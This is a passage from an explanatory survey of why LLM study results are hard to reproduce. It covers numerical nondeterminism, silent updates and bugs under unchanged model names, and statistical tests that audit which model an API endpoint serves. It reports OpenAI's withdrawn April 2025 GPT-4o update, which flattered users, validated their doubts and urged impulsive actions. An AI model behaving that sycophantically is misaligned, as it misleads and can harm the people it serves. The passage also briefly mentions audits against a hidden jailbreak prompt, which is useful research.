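On a shared server, deterministic requests can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request out of 11 required a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56 percent. The paper suggests that this is why companies have largely kept deterministic serving for debugging. Its method generates text the fast way, rechecks it with a fixed order of addition, and goes back to redo the text wherever the two results differ. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads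 batches so that they always have the same shape. The CoRun paper found that LLM-42's method works well when few requests need determinism, but is slower than batch-invariant kernels when all of them do, as in a model evaluation.

According to *Vosti* (2026), getting the same output each time requires both correct kernels and a scheduler and cache that supply them with the same inputs.

### Precision, hardware and long replies

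Yuan and colleagues measured how much these effects change benchmark scores. They ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, one for each combination of GPU type (two types), GPU count (two or four), and batch size (three sizes). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

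| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three AIME problems. On MATH500, the same model's replies differed across the setups for more than 90 percent of problems, but its accuracy varied by only about one point. Numerical variation therefore affects a study of wording, or of one particular reply, much more than it affects an average over hundreds of questions. It also affects studies of length. On AIME, the length of the reasoning models' replies to the same problem had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens in BF16, which could easily hide the effect of a method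 for shortening reasoning.

FP32 nearly removes the variation but roughly doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 percent of replies diverged.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared greedy replies across three types of GPU. Depending on the model and benchmark, the replies differed between at least two GPU types on 31 to 100 percent of problems. On a single type of GPU, up to 25 percent of pairs of replies differed when only the batch changed.

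Their measurements also explain why small shifts affect so many replies. A token changes only if the shift goes against the leading token and is larger than its lead. If p is the chance of this at each token, the chance that a reply of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L

About 1 percent of tokens had a lead of less than 0.1, and smaller leads were proportionally rarer. Switching between GPU types in BF16 typically shifted the lead by 0.063. About 0.6 percent of tokens have a lead smaller than that, and half the shifts widen the lead, so p is about 0.3 percent. A 300-token reply then has about a 60 percent chance of changing, and a 1,000-token reply about 95 percent. These figures are probably somewhat high, because a fuller version of this calculation by Cooper and colleagues typically predicted about one and a half times the divergence they measured.

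Greater precision makes changes rarer but does not rule them out, because near-ties can be arbitrarily close. LayerCast still left differences on up to 0.51 percent of problems. Cooper and colleagues therefore fixed the order of addition in most of the model's arithmetic, which produced identical results for those parts on all three GPU types. One reply still differed, and they traced the difference to an attention kernel they had not replaced.

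### Probabilities, probes and fine-tuning

Most token probabilities barely change when the same prompt is run again. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying sets of other prompts, using four models and four types of processor. They tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90 percent of those probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percent, and about 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The large variations were in probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

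This pattern follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, a small change in a token's score changes its probability p by approximately

change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × change in score

If a token's score rises by 0.1, a probability of 50 percent rises by about 2.5 points, but one of 99 percent rises by only about 0.1 points. A model that gives one token a high probability at each step is therefore less exposed to such changes than one that often gives several tokens similar probabilities. Fu and colleagues suggest that researchers could estimate this exposure from the token probabilities of a single run, if the API still returns them.

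Numerical variation can also affect safety monitoring, since some classifiers use probes that read a model's activations. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one batch size and number format and tested them under others. Only 0.076 percent of verdicts changed when the probes read just the prompt, compared with 12.9 percent when they read generated text that had diverged. When the generated tokens stayed the same, about 0.1 percent changed, so the new text caused most of the changes. Changing only the batch size in BF16 made a quarter of replies diverge by the twentieth token. Khatri's probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, so the rates may not carry over to safety classifiers. But numerical variation could plausibly cause a safety classifier that reads replies to block one run of a prompt and allow the next.

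Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to make the model itself less sensitive by fine-tuning small models with a penalty whenever the two leading scores were too close. On a set of school mathematics problems, this cut token changes by 35 percent and reduced the share of replies that diverged from 53.8 to 38.1 percent. It also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Fine-tuning may suit a developer who wants a steadier product, but it doesn't help a researcher study an existing model, because it changes the weights.

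### What a seed controls

Many APIs and serving programs accept a seed, a number that determines the sequence of pseudo-random draws. Researchers sometimes expect a fixed seed to make a study repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) distinguishes the places where variation can enter an AI agent's work. For a single reply, there are three such places.

| Kind of variation | What changes | Does a fixed seed remove it? |
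|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random draw of each token | Yes, if the probabilities stay the same |
| Numerical | Rounding, through the batch, GPU or number format | No |
| System | The prompt, checkpoint, settings or software | No |

At temperature zero a seed has no effect, because there is no random draw to repeat. Above zero, the same seed can still give different replies. Suppose the software picks answer A whenever the random number is below A's probability, and the seed always produces 0.505. The reply is A if A's probability is 0.51, but B if a different batch lowers that probability to 0.50. OpenAI has promised only "mostly consistent" output from its seed setting, as Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS*.

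Changes in the surrounding system can be mistaken for numerical differences. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, so the system prompt changed when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight. As a result, up to 37.6 percent of test prompts gave different replies on different GPUs when the replies would otherwise have matched. The date change therefore looked like a hardware effect. The team held the date constant for its reported results.

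### One reproducible reply or many samples

Some researchers and engineers want bitwise reproducible serving, in which the same request always produces exactly the same numbers and text. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested an untrained model twice on the same geometry problem, with greedy decoding and a fixed seed. The replies matched for 1,523 characters and then diverged, and the scoring method recorded a lost ability even though the model had not changed. Reproducible serving would have prevented this error. It would also help software teams tell real changes from noise and help companies in regulated fields replay a reply for an auditor.

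He and colleagues also describe a use for identical arithmetic in training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own replies, but the program that generates them and the program that updates the weights often calculate slightly different probabilities for them. In their experiment, training collapsed without a correction for this mismatch. When both programs used identical arithmetic, the mismatch was exactly zero and training remained stable.

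Joshi and colleagues take the opposite side, arguing that a language model defines a distribution over replies and that a single reply is the wrong measurement of it. If a model gives option A a probability of 51 percent and option B 49 percent at a temperature of 1, it will always reply A at temperature zero, just as it would if the split were 95 to 5. A researcher who asked 100 such questions at temperature zero would record A every time and report an overwhelming preference, even though the model is almost evenly split.

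That answer is also fragile. A's lead in score is the natural logarithm of 51/49, or 0.04, which is smaller than the typical shift of 0.063 between GPU types. At temperature zero, which hides the model's uncertainty, a shift of that size against A would change the answer from A every time to B every time. A researcher who sampled many replies would barely notice the shift, because the probability of A would fall only from 51 to about 49.4 percent.

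Repeated sampling also helps detect rare behavior. If a model gives a dangerous reply 1 percent of the time, one greedy reply probably won't show it, while 300 independent samples have a 95 percent chance of including at least one dangerous reply. Joshi and colleagues report that tests based on single deterministic replies consistently underestimated such risks.

However, much of this is an argument against temperature zero rather than against reproducible arithmetic. A server with batch-invariant kernels can still sample a thousand replies with a thousand seeds, and anyone with the same setup could reproduce each one. Joshi and colleagues accept that bitwise reproducibility is valuable for debugging and some scientific audits, but they object to making it the default goal. For most studies of behavior, they would ask for distributional reproducibility, meaning that repeated studies find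 each kind of reply at about the same rate each time, even if no two replies match word for word.

Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers with enough computing power sample several replies at a temperature above zero and report the average accuracy, average length and error bars. They recommend the FP32 number format for researchers who can do only one greedy run. Researchers using a company's API usually can't choose the number format, so they have to rely on repeated sampling.

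## Updates and faults under an unchanged model name

Repeated sampling shows how much replies vary at one time, but it doesn't protect a study against a change partway through. A company can move an alias to a new checkpoint, change a default setting, replace its serving software or introduce a bug without changing the model's name.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

By June 2023, many users suspected that OpenAI's models had been getting worse. OpenAI replied that the models in its API were static, but Willison (2023) noted that this statement did not mention ChatGPT. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through the API. In its best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy in identifying whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, as Scientific American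 reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's usual answer had changed but its ability had not, because neither version really checked for divisors.

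Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own.

| GPT-4 snapshot | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The March snapshot's 70 percent on composites could reflect real skill or a shortcut. About 67 percent of the composites in the test's range, 1,000 to 20,000, end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84 percent overall, as the March snapshot did. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, so this shortcut would not have worked on their test. The shortcut may not be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues read eight of the March replies and found the reasoning mostly sound.

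A change in behavior can still have large effects. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 gave replies that averaged 638 characters in March but only about four in June. On another task, counting numbers with a certain property, the same instruction raised accuracy from 27 to 84 percent in March but only from 32 to 35 percent in June. The two snapshots did about equally well without the instruction, but the June one had largely stopped following it.

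The programming results were even easier to misread. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June, mainly because the June snapshot put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June snapshot passed 70 percent of the tests, compared with 52 percent for the March snapshot.

Chen and colleagues also checked how much of a change could be random. GPT-3.5's answers to 27 percent of opinion survey questions changed between March and June. Running the March snapshot twice changed 2.8 percent of answers, and running the June snapshot twice changed 7 percent, so sampling explains little of the difference.

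### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

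OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. A researcher who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT every day that week could have reached the old checkpoint, the new one, the new one with a different prompt, and the old one again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update was one of five major ones to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year.

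### Quieter changes

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists many smaller updates under unchanged names. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "If you want…". A study that counts how often replies offer further help, as Pu and colleagues' study did, could get different results before and after that update. In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, which might help explain the two-month reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found.

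A provider can change a model's settings without changing its weights. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster replies. It also reduced the "Extended" setting by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. For those 25 days, a researcher who chose "Extended" got less reasoning under the same label.

A date in a model's name doesn't always prevent the provider from switching the model either. When Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May 2025, Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that the March version, 03-25, "now points to" the May version, 05-06. Google later redirected the May version too, according to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* The user who asked had noticed changes in the style, detail and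 correctness of the output.

### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded to complaints that Claude 3 had declined since its launch. He wrote that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and that the company saw nowhere that drift could occur (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Sixteen months later, three bugs made Claude's replies worse even though nobody had changed the weights. Anthropic explained the bugs in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025).

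The longest-lasting bug was a routing error. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 at first went to servers meant for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon Bedrock, which also hosts Claude, the share never exceeded 0.18 percent, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004 percent. Two teams that requested the same snapshot through different hosts could therefore have had very different chances of a bad reply.

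The routing was also sticky, so later messages in a misrouted conversation probably went to the wrong server too. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. A researcher running long conversations would have seen bad replies concentrated in a few conversations instead of spread evenly across all of them.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and syntax errors into code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight, but only on Anthropic's own service.

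The same week, a code change triggered a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Before sampling with top_p, software has to find the most likely tokens, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this on TPUs. Some steps ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so they could rank different tokens first, and sometimes the most likely token was dropped. In the earlier business plan example, losing "promising" would raise the probability of "risky" from 24 to 73 percent. Setting the temperature to zero would not help, because the software would pick "risky".

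Anthropic had seen a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. Its engineers removed the workaround on 26 August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a deeper fault in the approximate method. The fault depended on the batch size and could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company switched to an exact method, though this change can slightly alter which tokens pass the top_p cutoff.

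Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so it has to check every infrastructure change on all three (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025).

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Complaints about Claude rose again in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the software around the model. These changes gave users of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code five different setups in under seven weeks.

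| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | None |
| 4 to 26 March | Medium | None |
| 26 March to 7 April | Medium | Bug that cleared reasoning |
| 7 to 10 April | High | Bug that cleared reasoning |
| 10 to 16 April | High | None |
| 16 to 20 April | High | Length limit |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium because Opus 4.6's reasoning sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.

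The bug came from a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it did so on every later turn, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. A benchmark that runs without a break would never trigger the bug, because it only appeared after an idle period.

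The length limit was an instruction in the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing before the release showed no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

None of the three changes affected the API. A researcher who investigated the complaints through the API would have found no decline and might have dismissed them, even though the product had become worse. But the changes did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, so researchers could have encountered these problems without using any of Anthropic's apps.

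### Why users noticed first

Some faults were too rare for an ordinary benchmark to catch. When the routing error affected 0.8 percent of requests, a test with one request per question would have lost at most 0.8 points on average, even if every misrouted reply had been wrong. Anthropic also found that Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark that scored only the final result could miss those mistakes. Users sent far more requests than a benchmark would, and some could report conversations that had been bad throughout.

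Small declines are also hard to tell from chance. To detect a fall in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, a researcher who gives each version its own set of tasks needs about this many per version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real decline. For a fall from 80 to 77 percent, n is about 2,900, far more tasks than many benchmarks contain. Giving both versions the same tasks usually reduces the number needed.

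What a company tests internally can also differ from what users receive. In 2025, Anthropic did not continuously run its quality evaluations on the servers that handled real traffic, and privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. In 2026, many of its staff used a test build of Claude Code instead of the public one, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions.

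OpenAI released an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o without testing it for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but a trial that depends on users' approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial.

User complaints are useful warnings but weak evidence of what changed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the common explanation that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations the more they use it. Automated checks sometimes detect problems too. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot it had released less than a week earlier, after its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags.

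### What a pinned snapshot guarantees

Researchers can pin a snapshot by requesting its exact name. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that snapshots with the same date were identical across all platforms and did not change. However, the different error rates on Anthropic's service, Bedrock and Vertex AI showed that replies can differ even when the weights are the same.

| What changes | Does pinning a snapshot prevent it? |
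|---|---|
| The checkpoint | Yes, unless the company redirects the name |
| A default setting | Not reliably; the researcher should set the value in each request |
| Serving software, including bugs | No |
| Safety classifiers | No |
| The app's system prompt or tools | No, but a bare API call leaves these out |

Anthropic now says that if a previously stable snapshot starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Pinning a snapshot therefore makes a new checkpoint an unlikely explanation for changed results, but the systems around the model may still have changed.

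### Retirement and replication

Companies eventually shut snapshots down. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 snapshot to shut down on 23 October 2026.

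Narayanan and Kapoor could test composite numbers in 2023 only because both snapshots were still available. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and replies, so anyone can still check whether the March snapshot's correct answers follow the last-digit pattern. But nobody without special access can now test either snapshot on new numbers.

The models tested in newer studies can be retired within months. Wang and colleagues and Encarnación and colleagues both used `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` to compare apps and APIs. OpenAI announced the model's retirement in May 2026 and scheduled the shutdown for 10 August. In ChatGPT, retirement can also change the model in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

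Access to a model can end earlier for a team that wants to repeat a study than for the researchers who first ran it. Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* defines a deprecated model as one that is closed to new customers but remains available to existing users until its retirement date.

Once a company retires a snapshot, the obvious substitute is the replacement it recommends. For both GPT-4 snapshots that Chen and colleagues tested, OpenAI recommends a much newer model. If an old study repeated on the new model gives a different result, the original finding may have been wrong, or the two models may behave differently. Researchers who used downloadable weights can avoid this problem by keeping a copy, which the developer can't shut down.

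## Testing which model an endpoint serves

A researcher who pins a provider and a snapshot still has to trust that the provider runs the model it claims to. Several research teams have developed ways to check this from outside, and most need only the text of the replies.

### Asking the model its name

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is, but the answer is weak evidence. *who do llms self identify as*, a LessWrong post, tested 190 models with short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, without a system prompt. About 60 percent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, and about 8 percent of all replies were wrong. Some models tend to repeat the same wrong name. When Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude, so a researcher who got that reply from a Kimi endpoint could wrongly suspect that it was serving Claude instead.

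A correct answer doesn't prove much either. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact model name. A provider that replaced a large model with a smaller one from the same family would pass this check. The provider could also put a false name in the system prompt. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models gave their true identity much less often when told that they were Meta's LLaMA.

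### Comparing two sets of replies

A better check is to compare the endpoint's replies with those of a trusted copy of the model, such as the official weights running on the researcher's own hardware. The researcher sends both the same prompts with the same settings, then uses a two-sample test to judge whether both sets of replies could come from the same probability distribution. A good test rarely flags an endpoint that matches the copy (a low false-alarm rate) and usually flags one that doesn't (high power).

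Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured the difference between the two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two of the trusted copy's replies to a prompt, and y and y′ are two of the endpoint's. E averages over many such pairs, and k is a kernel, which measures how similar two replies are. The team's kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. If the endpoint matches the copy, replies are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the MMD is zero.

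Suppose every reply is a single word, so k is 1 if two replies match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy replies "promising" 70 percent of the time and "risky" 30 percent, while the endpoint gives each word half the time. The probability of a match is 0.58 for two replies from the copy, 0.50 for two from the endpoint, and 0.50 for one from each. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

The MMD between two limited sets of replies is rarely exactly zero, even when the models are identical. The researcher can shuffle replies between the two sets many times, as Kröger and Barkett did, to see how often the shuffled sets have an MMD at least as large as that of the original sets.

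In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked versions of a model, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. (A watermark is a hidden pattern in word choice that lets a provider recognize its own text.) Swaps between different models were easier to detect, with a power of 100 percent except between members of the Llama family, where it was about 75 percent for some pairs.

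Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints for four Llama models, from nine providers, in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies varied less than the official model's, so a different sampling setting might explain the gap. Liang, who was on the team, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the team published its code, so others can repeat the audit.

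### Ranking each reply against a trusted copy

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected only one reply per prompt from the endpoint and 100 from the trusted copy. They ranked each token in a reply by its place in the trusted model's list of likely next tokens, then averaged the logarithms of those ranks to score the reply. For each prompt, they found where the endpoint's score fell among the copy's 100 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

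If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, so the positions for many prompts should be evenly spread. If it runs a model that often picks words the trusted model finds unlikely, the positions bunch up at one end. The test measures the unevenness as

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i)]²

where n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest position. Perfectly even positions make the sum zero.

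The team simulated providers that divert from 0 to 100 percent of their requests to another version of the model. The table gives each test's power averaged over that range, with 100 API calls per test and a significance level of 5 percent.

| Version that replaced the official model | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
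| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit version of Gemma, which probably behaves much like the original. The rank test was less sensitive than the MMD test to trivial formatting differences. Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one place. The MMD test flagged the endpoint in every trial before the researchers restored the space, and in 21 percent of trials afterward. The rank test flagged it in 19 percent of trials with the space still missing.

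### When honest providers fail the test

An endpoint can differ from a trusted copy for many innocent reasons, such as a missing space or the provider's choice of default temperature, system prompt and repetition penalty. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusted several tests to allow for between 16 and 19 legitimate setups of the same model. After that adjustment, versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected a provider that diverted 10 percent of 200 requests to another model.

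The paper's test first finds the temperature at which the endpoint's replies, taken together, look most typical of the claimed model. It then counts the individual replies that still look highly unusual. With 200 requests, it flagged each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 6.9 percent of the time. When 10 percent of requests were diverted to another model, the test detected the diversion at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one of the other three, where the older Qwen3.6-27B stood in for Qwen3.8-27B, it never detected the diversion.

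Another approach is to find the known model that an endpoint most resembles. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, recorded how 94 models answered prompts such as "Name a sound" in one word. Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5 percent of the time. Parikh then checked 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they claimed to serve. One endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4. It identified itself as Gemma 4, and its billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. Of the other three mismatches, one was consistent with the claimed model with reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained.

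A two-sample test in the same audit flagged 22 endpoints as different from other hosts of the same model, but 18 of them matched the claimed model. Failing this test is therefore a reason to investigate an endpoint, but weak evidence that the provider has swapped the model.

Bills can also reveal hidden instructions. Parikh sent Grok 4.7 a one-line question that counted as 12 input tokens for GPT-4o, but was billed for 1,247. xAI or OpenRouter had probably added about 1,200 tokens of text.

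### How many calls it takes to find a diverted share

A provider that diverts only some requests is harder to catch, because most replies come from the right model. Suppose a fraction e of requests goes to another model, and a probe (a test prompt) exposes that model every time it answers. The chance of at least one exposure in m calls is

1 − (1 − e)^m

If e is 0.05, 59 calls give a chance of about 95 percent.

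Real probes need more calls, partly because the other model often gives a reply that the claimed model could also have given. If a probe exposes the other model only half the time, the chance of detecting it on each call falls from 5 to 2.5 percent, and the researcher needs 119 calls.

The claimed model will also occasionally give a suspicious reply. If it does so 1 percent of the time, an honest endpoint has a 70 percent chance of producing at least one in 119 calls, so the researcher can't treat a single suspicious reply as proof. Requiring eight or more suspicious replies in 380 calls would catch the diverting provider about 95 percent of the time and wrongly flag an honest one about 4 percent of the time, but this takes more than six times the original 59 calls.

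IRIS, a test from Zhang, Zhang and Qin's *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), uses this kind of count. It asks endpoints for random numbers or strings of digits. Models are poor at producing random numbers, and each has its own biases. A classifier learns these biases from known models' replies, then flags replies that look unlike the claimed model's. Before the audit begins, a small pilot on known models determines how many calls it will need.

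IRIS can also estimate the diverted share:

e = (f − a) / (q − a)

In this formula, f is the share of the endpoint's replies that are suspicious, a is the same share for the trusted reference, and q is the same share for the substitute. In the example above, a is 1 percent, q is 50 percent and f would be about 3.45 percent, which gives the correct answer of 5 percent. If the researcher has no sample of the substitute, q is unknown, but setting it to 100 percent gives a lower bound, here about 2.5 percent.

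Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS by mixing replies from 17 models on OpenRouter. With 80 calls and 30 percent of requests diverted, it detected the diversion 85 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. Its estimates of the diverted share were off by about 4 percentage points. These results cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The team excluded the other 54 pairs, whose replies were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related.

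Halving the share of requests diverted to another model roughly doubles the number of calls needed to detect the diversion if the probe separates the two models well, and quadruples it if the probe separates them poorly. Catching a provider that sends a few percent of requests to a close relative of the claimed model could therefore take a very large number of calls.

### Token probabilities and repeated tests

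Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which carry much more information than the single token that the software draws. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent endpoints the letter "x" and requested one token in reply. Because numerical variation makes log probabilities fluctuate, they averaged them over repeated requests and compared two batches:

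S = (1/n) × Σ |A(i) − B(i)|

A(i) and B(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in each batch, and n is the number of tokens. In tests on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

The team checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them, and of the providers the team contacted, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new checkpoint from new serving software, and only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

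A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text an endpoint returns. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability, so the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A small change to the model usually breaks this tie, and the endpoint then returns the same token every time. Three identical replies to one prompt would be weak evidence of a change, because an evenly tied prompt produces them a quarter of the time by chance. The team therefore used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days.

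Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. One change matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A researcher could run the same kind of check throughout a long study to learn whether the endpoint changed.

### What defeats these tests

Cai and colleagues examined how a provider could swap models without being detected. Small changes are hard to detect from text alone. Classifiers trained to tell a model's replies from those of its 8-bit versions were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Detection is even harder when a provider mixes replies from the original model and a substitute. When only 20 percent of replies came from an 8-bit version, the MMD test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one that served only the original model.

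A provider could also recognize test prompts and send only those to the real model. The rank test partly defends against this by using ordinary user questions, while requests for random digits or one-word answers are probably easier to spot. Finally, a provider can withhold information. If it doesn't disclose the temperature, it can blame a low benchmark score on that setting, and if it doesn't return token probabilities, researchers can't run the software check the team considers strongest.

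Numerical variation makes even token probabilities an inexact check of which model an endpoint serves, and it also affects replies at temperature zero. Across 100 prompts, commercial APIs never gave exactly the same reply as a local copy of the model.

### Attesting the software in secure hardware

Cai and colleagues suggest that providers could instead prove what they run by using a trusted execution environment. This part of a processor isolates code and data so that even the machine's operating system can't read or change them. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software, which changes if the software does, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user compares the signed hash with the published hash of the software and weights that the provider claims to run.

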